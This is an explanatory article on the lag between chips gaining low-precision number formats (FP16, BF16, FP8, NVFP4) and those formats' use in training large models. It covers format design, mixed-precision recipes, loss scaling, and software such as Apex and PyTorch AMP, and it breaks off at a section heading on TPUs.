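# Lags between hardware support for low-precision arithmetic and its use in frontier model training

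## Number formats, mixed precision and how a lag is dated

Low-precision arithmetic uses numbers stored in few bits. Researchers long trained neural networks in 32-bit floating point (FP32), and over the past decade chip makers have added circuits for 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers take up less memory, and their multipliers need less silicon and power, so more multipliers fit on a chip of a given size. Training a large model consists mostly of multiplications, so each shorter format can make training cheaper. Developers have usually adopted a new format some years after the first chips that supported it went on sale, a delay called the format's adoption lag.

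Nvidia's H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), shows how much speed can go unused during such a lag. Nvidia (2022) announced the chip with preliminary ratings of 1,000 trillion operations per second in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format, and 2,000 trillion in the new 8-bit format, FP8. The previous chip, the A100, was rated at 312 trillion in BF16 and had no FP8 circuits. A team that moved to the H100 and kept training in BF16 therefore got 3.2 times the peak throughput, and switching to FP8 could double that again. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit chip performance grows by 36% a year. At that rate, the doubling from FP8 equals about 2.3 years of chip progress.

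Open-source large models did not use FP8 training until about two years after the first H100 systems shipped. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Zhao, Deng and colleagues write that Nvidia's software had supported FP8 training "for some time", but that no open-source large model had used it before DeepSeek-V3, which their company, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, released in December 2024. The 16-bit formats also took years to spread. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) puts both at half of all models by around year three. These delays are partly explained by the reduced range and precision of shorter number formats.

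### Range and spacing

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign *s*, a group of bits holds the exponent *e*, and the remaining bits hold the mantissa *m*, the digits after the point. The value is

(−1)ˢ × 1.*m* × 2^(*e* − bias)

where the bias is a fixed constant that lets the exponent field stand for negative powers as well as positive ones. Take the 8-bit pattern 0 0111 100 in the FP8 variant called E4M3, which has four exponent bits, three mantissa bits and a bias of 7. The exponent field 0111 is 7, so the power of two is 2⁰; the mantissa 100 is one half; the number is 1.5.

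A floating-point format's exponent bits set its range, and its mantissa bits set its precision. With *M* mantissa bits there are 2ᴹ values from 1 up to but not including 2, so the spacing just above 1 is 2⁻ᴹ. The spacing doubles at every power of two, so relative precision stays roughly constant while absolute precision falls as the numbers get larger. FP16 numbers, for example, are about 0.00098 apart just above 1 and 0.5 apart between 512 and 1,024.

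| Format | Bits | Sign / exponent / mantissa | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Spacing just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 8 | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | 0.0020 | 0.125 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 8 | 1 / 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | 0.25 |
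| NVFP4 (before scaling) | 4, plus shared scale factors | 1 / 2 / 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The smallest values for FP32, FP16 and FP8 are subnormal numbers, which drop the leading 1 and fill the gap between the smallest normal number and zero, with fewer significant digits closer to zero. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) lists no subnormals for BF16, so the BF16 entry is the smallest normal number.

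FP16 and BF16 divide their 16 bits differently. BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 bits cut off, and Kalamkar and colleagues emulated it by rounding FP32 values and setting the lower half of each to zero. It keeps the range of FP32, but its values are spaced eight times more coarsely than those of FP16. Gradients are often too small for FP16 to represent, so FP16 training usually needs loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a constant to bring the gradients back into range.

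No single 8-bit format suited all the values used in training, so *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), a joint proposal from Nvidia, Arm and Intel, recommended E4M3 for weights and activations (the values that flow forward through the network) and E5M2, which has a wider range, for gradients. To extend E4M3's range, the proposal dropped its codes for infinity and kept only one bit pattern, apart from the sign, for "not a number". This freed codes for seven more magnitudes and raised the maximum from 240 to 448.

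NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Training a network needs more than these, so each block of 16 neighbouring values shares an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the storage to 4.5 bits per value.

### One training step in a linear layer

The linear layer is the workhorse of a modern language model. It multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the weights are what training adjusts. Let X be the input, with one row for each token (a word or a piece of one), and let W be the weights. The forward pass computes

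Y = X W

The rest of the network turns Y into a prediction, and a loss function measures how wrong the prediction is. Training then runs backwards. The layer receives G, the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, which records how the loss would change if each entry of Y moved a little. From G come two further products:

gradient for the input = G Wᵀ

gradient for the weights = Xᵀ G

The gradient for the input passes down to the layer below, where it serves as G. The gradient for the weights goes to the optimiser, the rule that sets how far to move each weight.

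All three products require the same number of operations. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs that processes 2,048 tokens at once, each product takes about 34 billion multiply-and-add operations, or around 103 billion in all. The weight update afterwards does a few operations on each of some 17 million weights. This difference explains why matrix multiplication dominates pretraining, as Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) write in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, and why chip makers build their short-format circuits for matrix multiplication and little else.

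The three products use only three tensors (arrays of numbers), X, W and G, and each tensor appears in two of them. These are the tensors a developer can shorten. Mixed-precision training rounds them to the short format just before each multiplication and keeps most of the surrounding quantities in a longer format.

The first values to keep in a longer format are the running totals inside a matrix multiplication. Each entry of Y in the example above is a sum of 4,096 products, and a sum that long can lose accuracy in a short format. If 1.0 is added repeatedly in FP16, the total stops at 2,048, because FP16 cannot represent 2,049 and the sum rounds back down. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017), the Baidu and Nvidia paper that laid out the FP16 method, reported that some networks fell short of their FP32 accuracy unless the products were accumulated in FP32. Nvidia's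 V100 GPU could do this directly, because its Tensor Cores, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, could take FP16 inputs and add up the products in FP32.

Narang and colleagues converted outputs back to FP16 before writing them to memory, but computed softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities) and the large sums in normalisation layers in FP32. Micikevicius and colleagues left the outputs of FP8 multiplications in a wider format, because the next operation is typically a normalisation or a non-linear function that needs the extra digits.

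Training in 4 bits leaves more of the network in higher precision than training in longer formats does. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a recipe in which the 4-bit matrix multiplications output their results in BF16 or FP32. Embeddings, the output layer, normalisation, softmax and the matrix products inside the attention mechanism stay in their original precision, and the weight gradients and optimiser state stay in FP32. Training diverged when all linear layers ran in 4 bits, so for a 12-billion-parameter model Nvidia kept 16% of them in BF16, mostly at the end of the network.

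### Why the weights need a long copy

W is a special case because it can be in a low-precision format when the layer multiplies by it, but usually needs a higher-precision one when training makes small updates to it.

If an FP16 weight equals 1.0 and the optimiser adds 0.0001 at each step, the weight never changes. The next FP16 number above 1.0 is about 1.00098, so 1.0001 rounds back to 1.0 each time, and after a thousand steps the weight is still 1.0 instead of 1.1. In FP32 the spacing just above 1.0 is about 0.00000012, so each update is more than 800 times the spacing and is kept.

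The usual remedy is to keep master weights, an FP32 copy of every weight. The optimiser applies all updates to the master weights, and the software rounds them to a lower-precision copy before each forward pass. In the example, the master weight reaches 1.0005 on the fifth step, just over halfway to 1.00098, so the FP16 copy rounds up to that value. A BF16 copy would first change on the fortieth step, and an E4M3 copy, without a scale factor, only after more than 600 steps.

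Narang and colleagues gave the general rule that an update can vanish in FP16 once the weight is about 2,048 times larger than it (the ratio in the example is 10,000), and that any update smaller than 2⁻²⁴ vanishes whatever the size of the weight. They tested an FP32 master copy of the weights on a Mandarin speech recogniser trained on about 800 hours of audio. With the master copy, the FP16 run matched the FP32 baseline. When they applied the updates directly to the FP16 weights, they reported a relative accuracy loss of 80%. In that run, about 5% of the weight gradients were already below 2⁻²⁴ before the optimiser multiplied them by the learning rate, which shrinks them further. The extra copy raised the memory for weights by half compared with plain FP32 training, but total memory still fell by roughly half because activations took up most of it and their memory use had halved.

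Master weights are a strong default, but they aren't always necessary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that short fine-tuning runs with large learning rates often work in BF16 alone, which fits the example, since large updates are not rounded away. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) reports that purely 16-bit hardware can match 32-bit accuracy on many models by using stochastic rounding and Kahan summation. In the FP16 example, stochastic rounding would round 1.0001 up to 1.00098 about one time in ten and down to 1.0 otherwise, so that the average is correct. Kahan summation stores the rounding error of each addition and feeds it into the next. Nvidia's 4-bit recipe of 2025 still uses FP32 master weights, so they seem to have remained the standard remedy for long pretraining runs.

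Doubling a chip's peak throughput in a low-precision format less than doubles training speed, because only the matrix multiplications get faster. Softmax, normalisation, weight updates and much of the data movement take as long as before. Training also never reaches peak throughput, and an estimate cited by Epoch AI puts machine-learning runs at 20% to 70% of it.

### Four dates and a starting point

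The history of a format has four events that outsiders can try to date.

- Hardware shipping: customers receive the first chips that run the format at its full rated speed.
- Usable software: a library comes out with which a team outside the chip maker can train in the format without writing its own matrix-multiplication code.
- First large public training run: a developer releases a large model and discloses that it trained the model in the format.
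- Half of known models: the format accounts for half of new models whose training format is public knowledge.

An adoption lag runs from the hardware date to one of the other three dates. The same format can have a short lag to usable software and a long one to use in half of known models, so a lag figure is close to meaningless without its endpoint.

The starting point matters nearly as much, and for the H100 it can change the measured lag by about a third. Nvidia announced the chip in March 2022 and planned to ship systems in the third quarter. In September, AnandTech's *NVIDIA: H100 Hopper Accelerator Now in Full Production* (2022) reported that the date had slipped to October, with Nvidia's own DGX servers to follow in the first quarter of 2023. SiliconANGLE's *First systems powered by Nvidia's powerful new H100 GPUs to launch next month* (2022) also gave the October date. DeepSeek-V3,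 which its developer describes as the first open-source large model trained in FP8, came out in December 2024. That is 33 months after the announcement, 26 months after the first systems, and under two years after the DGX servers.

There is a case for starting the count later still, when the chip is widely owned, because laboratories do not replace their clusters the month a new GPU comes out. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post from a 2023 research mentorship programme, found that training runs frequently use out-of-date hardware, and people associated with the open research group EleutherAI indicated that they do not think much about delaying a run to wait for better chips. A team with a cluster of A100s cannot train in fast FP8 however good the software is. Counting from wide ownership would exclude this purchasing delay and leave the delay due to software and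 numerical problems, which matters more for explaining why formats spread slowly. But nobody publishes the date on which a chip became widely owned, so any threshold would be a guess.

The shipping date is the best compromise for measuring a lag, because customers could not have started training on the hardware sooner and trade reporters record the date to the month. The announcement date is also useful to a forecaster who wants to know how much warning a new format gives. Shipping dates are specific to a chipmaker. Kalamkar and colleagues wrote in 2019 that BF16 was in use mainly within Google's ecosystem, so a team on Google's chips and a team on Nvidia's had different hardware dates for the same format.

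Several leading laboratories say little about how they train, so the first publicly disclosed large run in a number format may not be the first one. A lag measured to that run is therefore an upper limit on the lag to the first large run, disclosed or not.

The half-way date depends on Epoch AI's survey, which identified the training format of 272, about a third, of 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025. A language model assigned the labels from technical reports and code repositories; when Epoch AI compared 194 of them with labels made by hand, it found 8 errors. Errors at that rate would hardly shift a curve measured in years, but the missing two-thirds of models might. Epoch AI notes that early adopters tend to be large for their year, often around or above the 90th percentile of training compute, and that the format of many high-profile recent models is unknown. If the models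 with unknown formats resemble the early adopters, the true half-way dates are somewhat earlier than the survey's estimates.

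## FP16 training on Nvidia GPUs, 2016 to 2020

FP16 training on Nvidia hardware starts with the Tesla P100, a data-centre GPU announced on 5 April 2016 (Smith 2016, *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator*). Its peak throughput was 21.2 trillion operations per second in FP16, twice its FP32 rate. According to R&D World, Nvidia planned to sell the chip in its own DGX-1 server from June 2016, with other server makers to follow in early 2017. Few customers had a use for the extra speed yet. Nvidia wrote in its technical overview of the chip that training typically ran on 32-bit data, but that leading techniques had reached similar accuracy in FP16.

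### Research before the hardware

Researchers had tried low-precision formats for decades, mostly on very small networks. *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* (Gupta et al., 2015) lists attempts back to 1989, when one group trained a network on 24-bit floating-point units. Studies in the early 1990s found 8 to 16 bits sufficient in most cases, but their networks often had a single hidden layer and only a few units.

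Gupta's team, at IBM, repeated the experiment with deeper networks and 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent and are evenly spaced. A small convolutional network trained in FP32 to read handwritten digits had a test error of 0.77%. With 16-bit numbers, training failed to converge under ordinary rounding but reached an error of 0.83% under stochastic rounding. The team also added up the products inside each matrix multiplication at full width and rounded only the total, a method Nvidia later built into its chips. The evidence was still limited, since both test sets consisted of small images and the arithmetic ran in simulation or on a prototype accelerator.

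Other groups cut the weights to one or two bits, but Narang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that these methods lost considerable accuracy on larger image networks. Many of the methods also kept the gradients in FP32. Two of the three matrix products in a linear layer involve the gradient G, so the backward pass still needed as much computation as before.

### The V100 and the 2017 recipe

Nvidia's next data-centre GPU, the V100, introduced Tensor Cores. *NVIDIA Raises Performance Bar with Volta GPU* (Feldman, 2017) gave their rate as 120 trillion operations per second, eight times the chip's FP32 rate. In July 2017 Nvidia gave 15 V100s, the first that any user received, to researchers at a computer-vision conference in Honolulu, according to *NVIDIA Releases First V100 GPUs into the Wild* (Feldman, 2017). Feldman expected wider availability in the same quarter.

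Unlike GPUs with Tensor Cores, earlier ones such as the P100 could not sum FP16 products in FP32. Users who needed accurate sums had to convert the numbers to FP32 before multiplying them, which kept the memory saving but lost the faster arithmetic.

Narang and colleagues published *Mixed Precision Training* in October 2017, three months after the first V100s shipped. Their method keeps master weights and sums in FP32 to guard against rounding errors in long additions, and uses loss scaling to handle gradients too small for FP16 to represent.

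A gradient of 1 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero in FP16 because it is closer to zero than to the smallest positive FP16 number, 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the loss by 32,768 (2¹⁵) before the backward pass raises the gradient to 3.2768 × 10⁻⁴. FP16 numbers of that size are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so the gradient rounds to 3.2759 × 10⁻⁴. The software converts this to FP32 and divides by 32,768, which gives 0.9997 × 10⁻⁸, an error of 0.03%. The division has to take place in FP32 because FP16 would round the result to zero again.

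Multiplying the loss once by 32,768 makes every gradient in the network 32,768 times larger because, by the chain rule, each step of the backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by something that does not depend on it, as in G Wᵀ and Xᵀ G. Narang and colleagues advised dividing the gradients by the same factor after the backward pass, before any other operation on them, so that developers could leave their learning rates and other settings unchanged.

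Loss scaling shifts the range of gradients that FP16 can represent but does not widen it. With a factor of 32,768, FP16 can hold gradients whose true size is between about 1.8 × 10⁻¹² and 2. Larger gradients overflow to infinity, so Narang and colleagues suggested choosing a factor whose product with the largest gradient stays below 65,504, FP16's maximum. They used factors from 8 to about 32,000, and many networks needed no scaling.

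The object detector Multibox SSD diverged when trained in FP16 without loss scaling, but it matched its FP32 accuracy when the loss was scaled by a factor of 8. That scaling preserves gradients between 2⁻²⁷ and 2⁻²⁴ that FP16 would otherwise lose, but nothing below that range, so the network evidently needed those values and could do without smaller ones.

| Network | Measure | FP32 | Mixed precision | Loss scaling |
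|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet accuracy | 56.77% | 56.93% | Not needed |
| VGG-D | ImageNet accuracy | 65.40% | 65.43% | Not needed |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet accuracy | 68.33% | 68.43% | Not needed |
| Inception v2 | ImageNet accuracy | 70.03% | 70.02% | Not needed |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet accuracy | 73.85% | 74.13% | Not needed |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | 75.92% | 76.04% | Not needed |
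| Faster R-CNN | Detection precision | 69.1% | 69.7% | Used; 68.6% without |
| Multibox SSD | Detection precision | 76.9% | 77.1% | Used; diverged without |
| DeepSpeech 2, English | Character error rate (lower is better) | 2.20 | 1.99 | Not stated |
| DeepSpeech 2, Mandarin | Character error rate (lower is better) | 15.82 | 15.01 | Not stated |

"Mixed Precision Training" also reported results for English-to-French translation networks, which matched FP32 when loss scaling was used and did slightly worse otherwise, and for an image generator, whose pictures looked comparable to those from FP32. Without loss scaling, bigLSTM, a language model with two layers of 8,192 cells, kept pace with FP32 for 300,000 iterations and then diverged, so a short trial run would have missed the problem. Scaling the loss by 128 prevented the divergence.

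The table is better evidence for "no measurable loss" than for a gain. The ImageNet differences are all under 0.3 points, and a 2020 post from PyTorch, the open-source deep-learning library, reported that repeated ResNet-50 runs varied by up to 0.4%. The speech results look like a real improvement, and Narang and colleagues suggested that FP16's coarseness might act as a mild regulariser (something that stops a network from memorising its training data). But they ran the speech experiments on older GPUs that stored numbers in FP16 and calculated in FP32. The larger speech model, with 215 million parameters, was the largest in the study. They reported that individual operations ran two to six times faster on Volta, but left the speed of whole networks to future work because the libraries were still early versions.

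### Dynamic loss scaling

A fixed loss-scaling factor has to suit a whole training run, even though gradients change size during it. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (Ott et al., 2018) found that the loss needs scaling down at the start of training, to avoid overflow, and scaling up near the end, when it is small. Software can easily detect overflow, because infinities spread into the weight gradients, but it can't detect underflow, because a gradient that rounded to zero looks the same as one that really is zero. Dynamic loss scaling therefore raises the factor until something overflows, then lowers it.

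Narang and colleagues had named this as future work. By the summer of 2018, Ott's team, mostly at Facebook, and a team at Nvidia had published working versions. The Nvidia team's *Large Scale Language Modeling* (Puri, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure in the most detail.

1. Start with a large factor, such as 65,536.
2. Run the forward pass, multiply the loss by the factor, and run the backward pass in FP16.
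3. Check the weight gradients for infinities and for "not a number" codes.
4. If there are any, throw the gradients away, leave the weights as they are, halve the factor and go on to the next batch of data.
5. If there are none, convert the gradients to FP32, divide by the factor and update the master weights.
6. After 2,000 steps in a row without an overflow, double the factor.

Suppose the largest gradient in a network is 3.5 and the loss-scaling factor starts at 65,536. The scaled gradient is 229,376, which overflows FP16, so the software skips the update and halves the factor. At 32,768 the scaled gradient is 114,688, which also overflows. At 16,384 it is 57,344, which fits, so training proceeds after two wasted batches. About 2,000 steps later, the software raises the factor back to 32,768. If the gradients haven't shrunk, it skips one update and returns to 16,384. In a steady run, the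 search therefore wastes about one step in 2,000, or 0.05% of the computation.

The weakness of loss scaling is that the whole network shares one factor. A single large gradient anywhere forces the factor down for every layer, and small gradients elsewhere may then underflow without warning. In a small demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), all the first-layer gradients underflow without scaling, and more than a third still do at a factor of 65,536. Meta's OPT-175B, a much larger language model from 2022, had repeated loss-scale failures.

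Puri and colleagues reported that their models did not converge without automatic loss scaling. Their recurrent network, which predicted the next character in 40 gigabytes of Amazon reviews, also needed FP32 for large sums, weight norms and the softmax loss. With those exceptions, FP16 cut training on eight V100s from 73.8 hours to 24.2. Because FP16 numbers take half the memory, the team could then double the batch size, which cut the time to 17.4 hours. The total speed-up was 4.2 times, on a chip whose peak throughput was eight times higher in FP16 than in FP32. The model's error on held-out text was within about 1% of the FP32 result.

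Ott and colleagues got a similar gain on a 210-million-parameter translation model that used the Transformer, the architecture behind most later language models. On the same eight V100s, training to a fixed quality took 1,429 minutes in FP32 and 495 in 16-bit, which was 2.9 times as fast, with no loss of translation quality. They also sent gradients between GPUs in FP16, which halved the network traffic.

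### From hand-written code to a library call

PyTorch users could already convert a model to FP16 with a single call to `.half()`, but for a fast and stable run they also had to keep master weights, write a loss scaler and find the operations that needed FP32. Nvidia also noted in its post on Apex that Tensor Cores could run a matrix multiplication only if all its dimensions were multiples of eight.

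Apex, a PyTorch extension that Nvidia released at the CVPR conference in mid-2018, automated much of this work. Nvidia announced the later version of its main feature, Amp (automatic mixed precision), at its own conference in March 2019. Amp always runs matrix multiplications and convolutions in FP16, because they gain the most, and functions such as the softmax loss in FP32. Other functions run in the format of their inputs, or in the longer format if the inputs differ. Amp does this by replacing PyTorch's functions with wrapped versions that convert the inputs first, a technique called monkey patching. Developers had to add only a few lines to a training script.

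Google and Nvidia built the equivalent for TensorFlow, Google's library. TensorFlow 1.x created a graph of all operations before running any, so the software could plan its conversions between FP16 and FP32 in advance. *Automated Mixed-Precision for TensorFlow Training* (Wanderman-Milne and Luehr, 2019) describes the method. The software first marks each operation as one that should always, sometimes or never run in FP16. It then extends FP16 to the "sometimes" operations that sit between two "always" ones, and inserts conversions only where FP16 and FP32 operations meet. For example, an addition between two matrix multiplications runs in FP16, which avoids the time needed to convert to FP32 and back.

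The first public version of automatic mixed precision, in Nvidia's software container of March 2019, did not work with TensorFlow's own tools for training on several GPUs. Nvidia reported that setting one environment variable turned the feature on, and that ResNet-50 training on a single V100 rose from 365 to 780 images a second. A faster compiler and a doubled batch size raised this to 1,205. The Chinese company Alibaba had by then run more than 10,000 training jobs with the feature in half a year, with gains of 1.4 to 1.6 times on image and language networks and up to 2.9 times on some others. Alibaba's results are a better guide to ordinary use than Nvidia's benchmarks. TensorFlow included automatic mixed precision from version 1.14, according to Nvidia's *Automatic Mixed Precision for Deep Learning*.

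PyTorch took longer to build in automatic mixed precision. In the forum thread *Torch.cuda.amp vs Nvidia apex?*, a developer who had worked on Apex Amp recalled that his team had published it as an experimental add-on because PyTorch did not yet have the hooks to include it cleanly. He wrote that asking people to install something separate "was a headache". Users had to compile Apex's extensions themselves, and a version that worked with one release of PyTorch might not work with the next.

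PyTorch's July 2020 post lists further faults. Apex could not save and restore a checkpoint (a saved copy of a run's state) bit for bit, so a run that stopped and resumed could drift away from one that had never stopped. This is a serious problem for runs that last several weeks. Apex also did not support Windows, and scripts that initialised it more than once, for instance to train several models in turn, had problems.

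PyTorch 1.6, released on 28 July 2020, included automatic mixed precision as a stable feature, built by developers from Nvidia and Facebook (PyTorch, 2020). The new module, `torch.cuda.amp`, has two parts. One switches to mixed precision only inside a marked block of code, whereas Apex alters PyTorch everywhere. The other is a dynamic loss scaler that can save its state with the checkpoint.

Once automatic mixed precision was in PyTorch's core library, the maintainers tested it with every change, so an update could no longer break it unnoticed. Other libraries could also rely on it being there, and the image library torchvision supported it in the same release. Nvidia's *PyTorch Release 20.06*, which documented its June 2020 container, had already called it the "future-proof" alternative to Apex. Nvidia kept Apex in that container only for models that still depended on it.

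Mixed precision remained optional. *Sockeye 3* (2022), a paper on a translation toolkit, reports that the toolkit still trained in FP32 by default, although switching to PyTorch's mixed precision more than tripled training throughput.

### The first large language models in FP16

The first model with billions of parameters whose developers documented FP16 training appears to have come from Nvidia. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) reports training an 8.3-billion-parameter model similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 and a 3.9-billion-parameter model similar to Google's BERT, using mixed precision with dynamic loss scaling to exploit the V100's Tensor Cores.

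Megatron-LM depended heavily on FP16 for its training speed. A single V100 sustained 39 trillion operations per second on a smaller model of 1.2 billion parameters, which was only 30% of the chip's peak but about two and a half times its peak in FP32. The 8.3-billion-parameter model ran at 15.1 quadrillion operations per second on 512 GPUs. Raul Puri and Bryan Catanzaro worked on both Megatron-LM and the 2018 character model, so the people who first used FP16 at this size were well placed to know the chip and its libraries.

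The training format of many well-known models from this period is hard to establish. Volunteers on the Hugging Face forum compiled a *Model pre-training precision database* because users kept running models in a format they had not been trained in. The volunteers wanted only entries with definite evidence, and noted that some papers do not state the format. Longformer, the Allen Institute for AI's long-document model, is on the FP16 list. Its developers trained it with Apex but kept the attention computation in FP32 to avoid numerical instability. The database does not list GPT-2, BERT or GPT-3 under any format.

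A volunteer list is weak evidence that nothing was published about those three, but it does show that people who needed the answer had not found it. GPT-2 came out before Megatron-LM, so OpenAI may have trained a large language model in FP16 first.

### The four dates for FP16

| Event | Date | Months after the P100 | Months after the V100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware shipping | June 2016 (P100); July 2017 (V100) | 0 | 0 |
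| Usable software | Mid-2018 (Apex) | About 24 | About 11 |
| First large public training run | September 2019 (Megatron-LM) | 39 | 26 |
| Half of known models | Around year three, in Epoch AI's survey | | |

Strictly, hardware support dates from June 2016, because the P100 ran FP16 at its full rated speed. The V100 is the better starting point for measuring how long the software and numerical work took. Some networks needed sums in FP32, which only the V100 could compute quickly, and Ott, Puri and Shoeybi all used V100s. The recipe came three months after the V100, and the first library about a year after it.

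The date of the first large run depends on what counts as large. Megatron-LM is the safer choice, though an undisclosed run may have come first. Ott's team trained its translation model on 128 V100s in June 2018, which would shorten the lag from the V100 to 11 months, but that run took only 85 minutes. Puri's run, on the same number of GPUs two months later, took four hours.

The date when software support arrived is also debatable. Ott's team was already training in FP16 with PyTorch when Apex came out, so expert users did not need the add-on. Developers who wanted a supported feature that would keep working after updates had to wait for PyTorch 1.6 in July 2020, three years after the first V100s. By then Nvidia was benchmarking the feature on the V100's successor, the A100.

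## bfloat16 on Google TPUs and Nvidia GPUs

Nvidia's first data-centre GPU with circuits for BF16 was the A100, announced in May 2020. Google had used BF16 in its own chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), since 2017. Google designed the TPUs, wrote their compiler and trained large models on them. On GPUs, this work was split among several organisations. Nvidia built the circuits, the developers of PyTorch and other libraries had to support them, and each laboratory had to decide whether to switch from FP16 to BF16.

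### Why Google chose BF16

BF16 started as a way to cut network traffic. Kalamkar and colleagues trace it to DistBelief, an early Google system that trained a neural network across many machines and shortened weights and activations to 16 bits before sending them between machines. Google later built BF16 multiplication into its second-generation chip, TPU v2.

One reason for using bfloat16 (BF16) was that its multipliers take up less chip area. *BFloat16* (Wang and Kanwar, 2019), a post by two Google employees, explains that a multiplier's area grows with the square of the mantissa's width. Including the leading 1, the mantissa is 8 bits wide in BF16, 11 in FP16 and 24 in FP32. By that rule, a BF16 multiplier needs 53% of the area of an FP16 one (64/121) and 11% of the area of an FP32 one (64/576). Google's own figures are about a half and an eighth.

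The other reason was accuracy. Google had trained many networks for its own products, and Wang and Kanwar write that these networks had proved far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to that of the mantissa. Few chip makers had such experience. Google's engineers called the approach codesign, and Chao and Saeta (2019) argued in the conference tutorial *Cloud TPU* that many of the remaining gains in computing would come from fitting chips to specific applications.

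### What BF16 keeps and what it gives up

BF16 has the same eight exponent bits as FP32, so a gradient within FP32's range is almost always within BF16's, and training needs no loss scaling. The gradient of 1 × 10⁻⁸ that FP16 could hold only after scaling becomes 1.0012 × 10⁻⁸ in BF16, an error of 0.12%. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that BF16 also avoids a delay on clusters, because loss scaling requires all the GPUs to check with one another before each weight update whether any of them overflowed.

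In exchange for its wide range, BF16 has coarse spacing, about 0.008 just above 1, so rounding to it can change a number by up to 0.4%. The problem is worst in long sums. A running total of ones stops growing at 256 in BF16, compared with 2,048 in FP16. TPUs therefore add up the products in FP32, as Nvidia's Tensor Cores do.

The matrix units of a TPU multiply in BF16 and need several passes for an FP32 multiplication, so when developers wrote a model in FP32, XLA, Google's compiler, inserted the conversions to BF16. XLA also used BF16 for other operations wherever this did not materially change the model's mathematics. Unlike Apex users, TPU users did not have to change their code.

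Developers could also store values in BF16. *bfloat16 floating-point format*, a copy of an old Wikipedia article, cites an April 2018 test in which RiseML compared a TPU v2 with a V100 and Google recommended its BF16 code for TensorFlow 1.7.0. In August 2019 Google was still working on a general mixed-precision interface for TensorFlow, and Wang and Kanwar pointed developers to `bfloat16_scope()` in the meantime. They advised keeping weights and gradients in FP32, converting activations to BF16, and occasionally running a baseline entirely in FP32 as a check.

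Google's reference models ran 4% to 47% faster after this extra work, or 13.9% faster on average. These gains were much smaller than the threefold speed-ups from FP16 on the V100, probably because the matrix units had already been multiplying in BF16. The remaining gains came from using less memory and spending less time moving data.

### Kalamkar and colleagues' test of BF16

There was little published evidence outside Google that BF16 worked. Google's engineers had described the format and their experience with it, but in 2019 Kalamkar and colleagues, from Intel and Facebook, wrote that only FP16 and a 16-bit integer format had a public training method with results on a wide variety of networks. They set out to provide the same for BF16.

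The researchers had no BF16 hardware, so they wrote a library, Quantlib, that imitated it on FP32 machines. Quantlib rounded the inputs of each matrix multiplication to BF16, the machine multiplied them in FP32, and Quantlib rounded the output to BF16 for the next layer. The researchers kept FP32 master weights and always left bias terms in FP32. In the image classifiers they also used BF16 for normalisation, activation functions and pooling, so nearly the whole forward and backward pass ran in 16 bits. In SR-GAN, an image generator, they converted only the inputs of the convolution layers to BF16.

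| Network | Task | Measure | FP32 | BF16 (emulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image classification | Top-1 accuracy | 57.4% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Image classification | Top-1 accuracy | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| GNMT | German to English | BLEU score | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| GNMT | Vietnamese to English | BLEU score | 17.1 | 18.3 |
| DC-GAN | Image generation | Inception score | 1.97 | 2.06 |
| SR-GAN | Image sharpening | Signal-to-noise ratio | 26.17 | 26.14 |
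| Deep & Cross Network | Predicting clicks on adverts | Log loss (lower is better) | 0.44372 | 0.44372 |
| Recommender network | Predicting clicks on adverts | Log loss (lower is better) | 0.12520 | 0.12520 |

The bfloat16 runs used the same settings and number of iterations as FP32, with no loss scaling. Avoiding loss scaling is the study's most useful result, because with FP16 developers had to tune that setting or leave it to software. The largest gap was in AlexNet's top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the network's five top predictions), which fell from 80.7% with FP32 to 80.1% with bfloat16.

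Kalamkar and colleagues also used the two advertising models to compare ways of converting FP32 numbers to BF16. Rounding to the nearest BF16 value matched the FP32 log loss to five decimal places. Cutting off the last 16 bits instead raised the log loss by 0.00021 in one model and 0.00017 in the other. These increases are about a fifth of the 0.001 that they describe as unacceptable in practice, so truncation would probably have been good enough.

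Because the study emulated BF16, it could not measure how much faster BF16 hardware would be. It also tested no Transformers (both GNMT translation models were recurrent networks). It therefore gave good evidence that BF16 was safe for the networks of 2015 to 2018, but weaker evidence about the language models that would soon use most of the computing power. Intel also had a commercial interest in the result. It had said in 2018 that its planned neural-network processor would support BF16. The team finished by training ResNet-50 with an exact software emulation of BF16 instructions for Intel's future Xeon processors, which reached 75.62% accuracy.

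### Large models on TPUs

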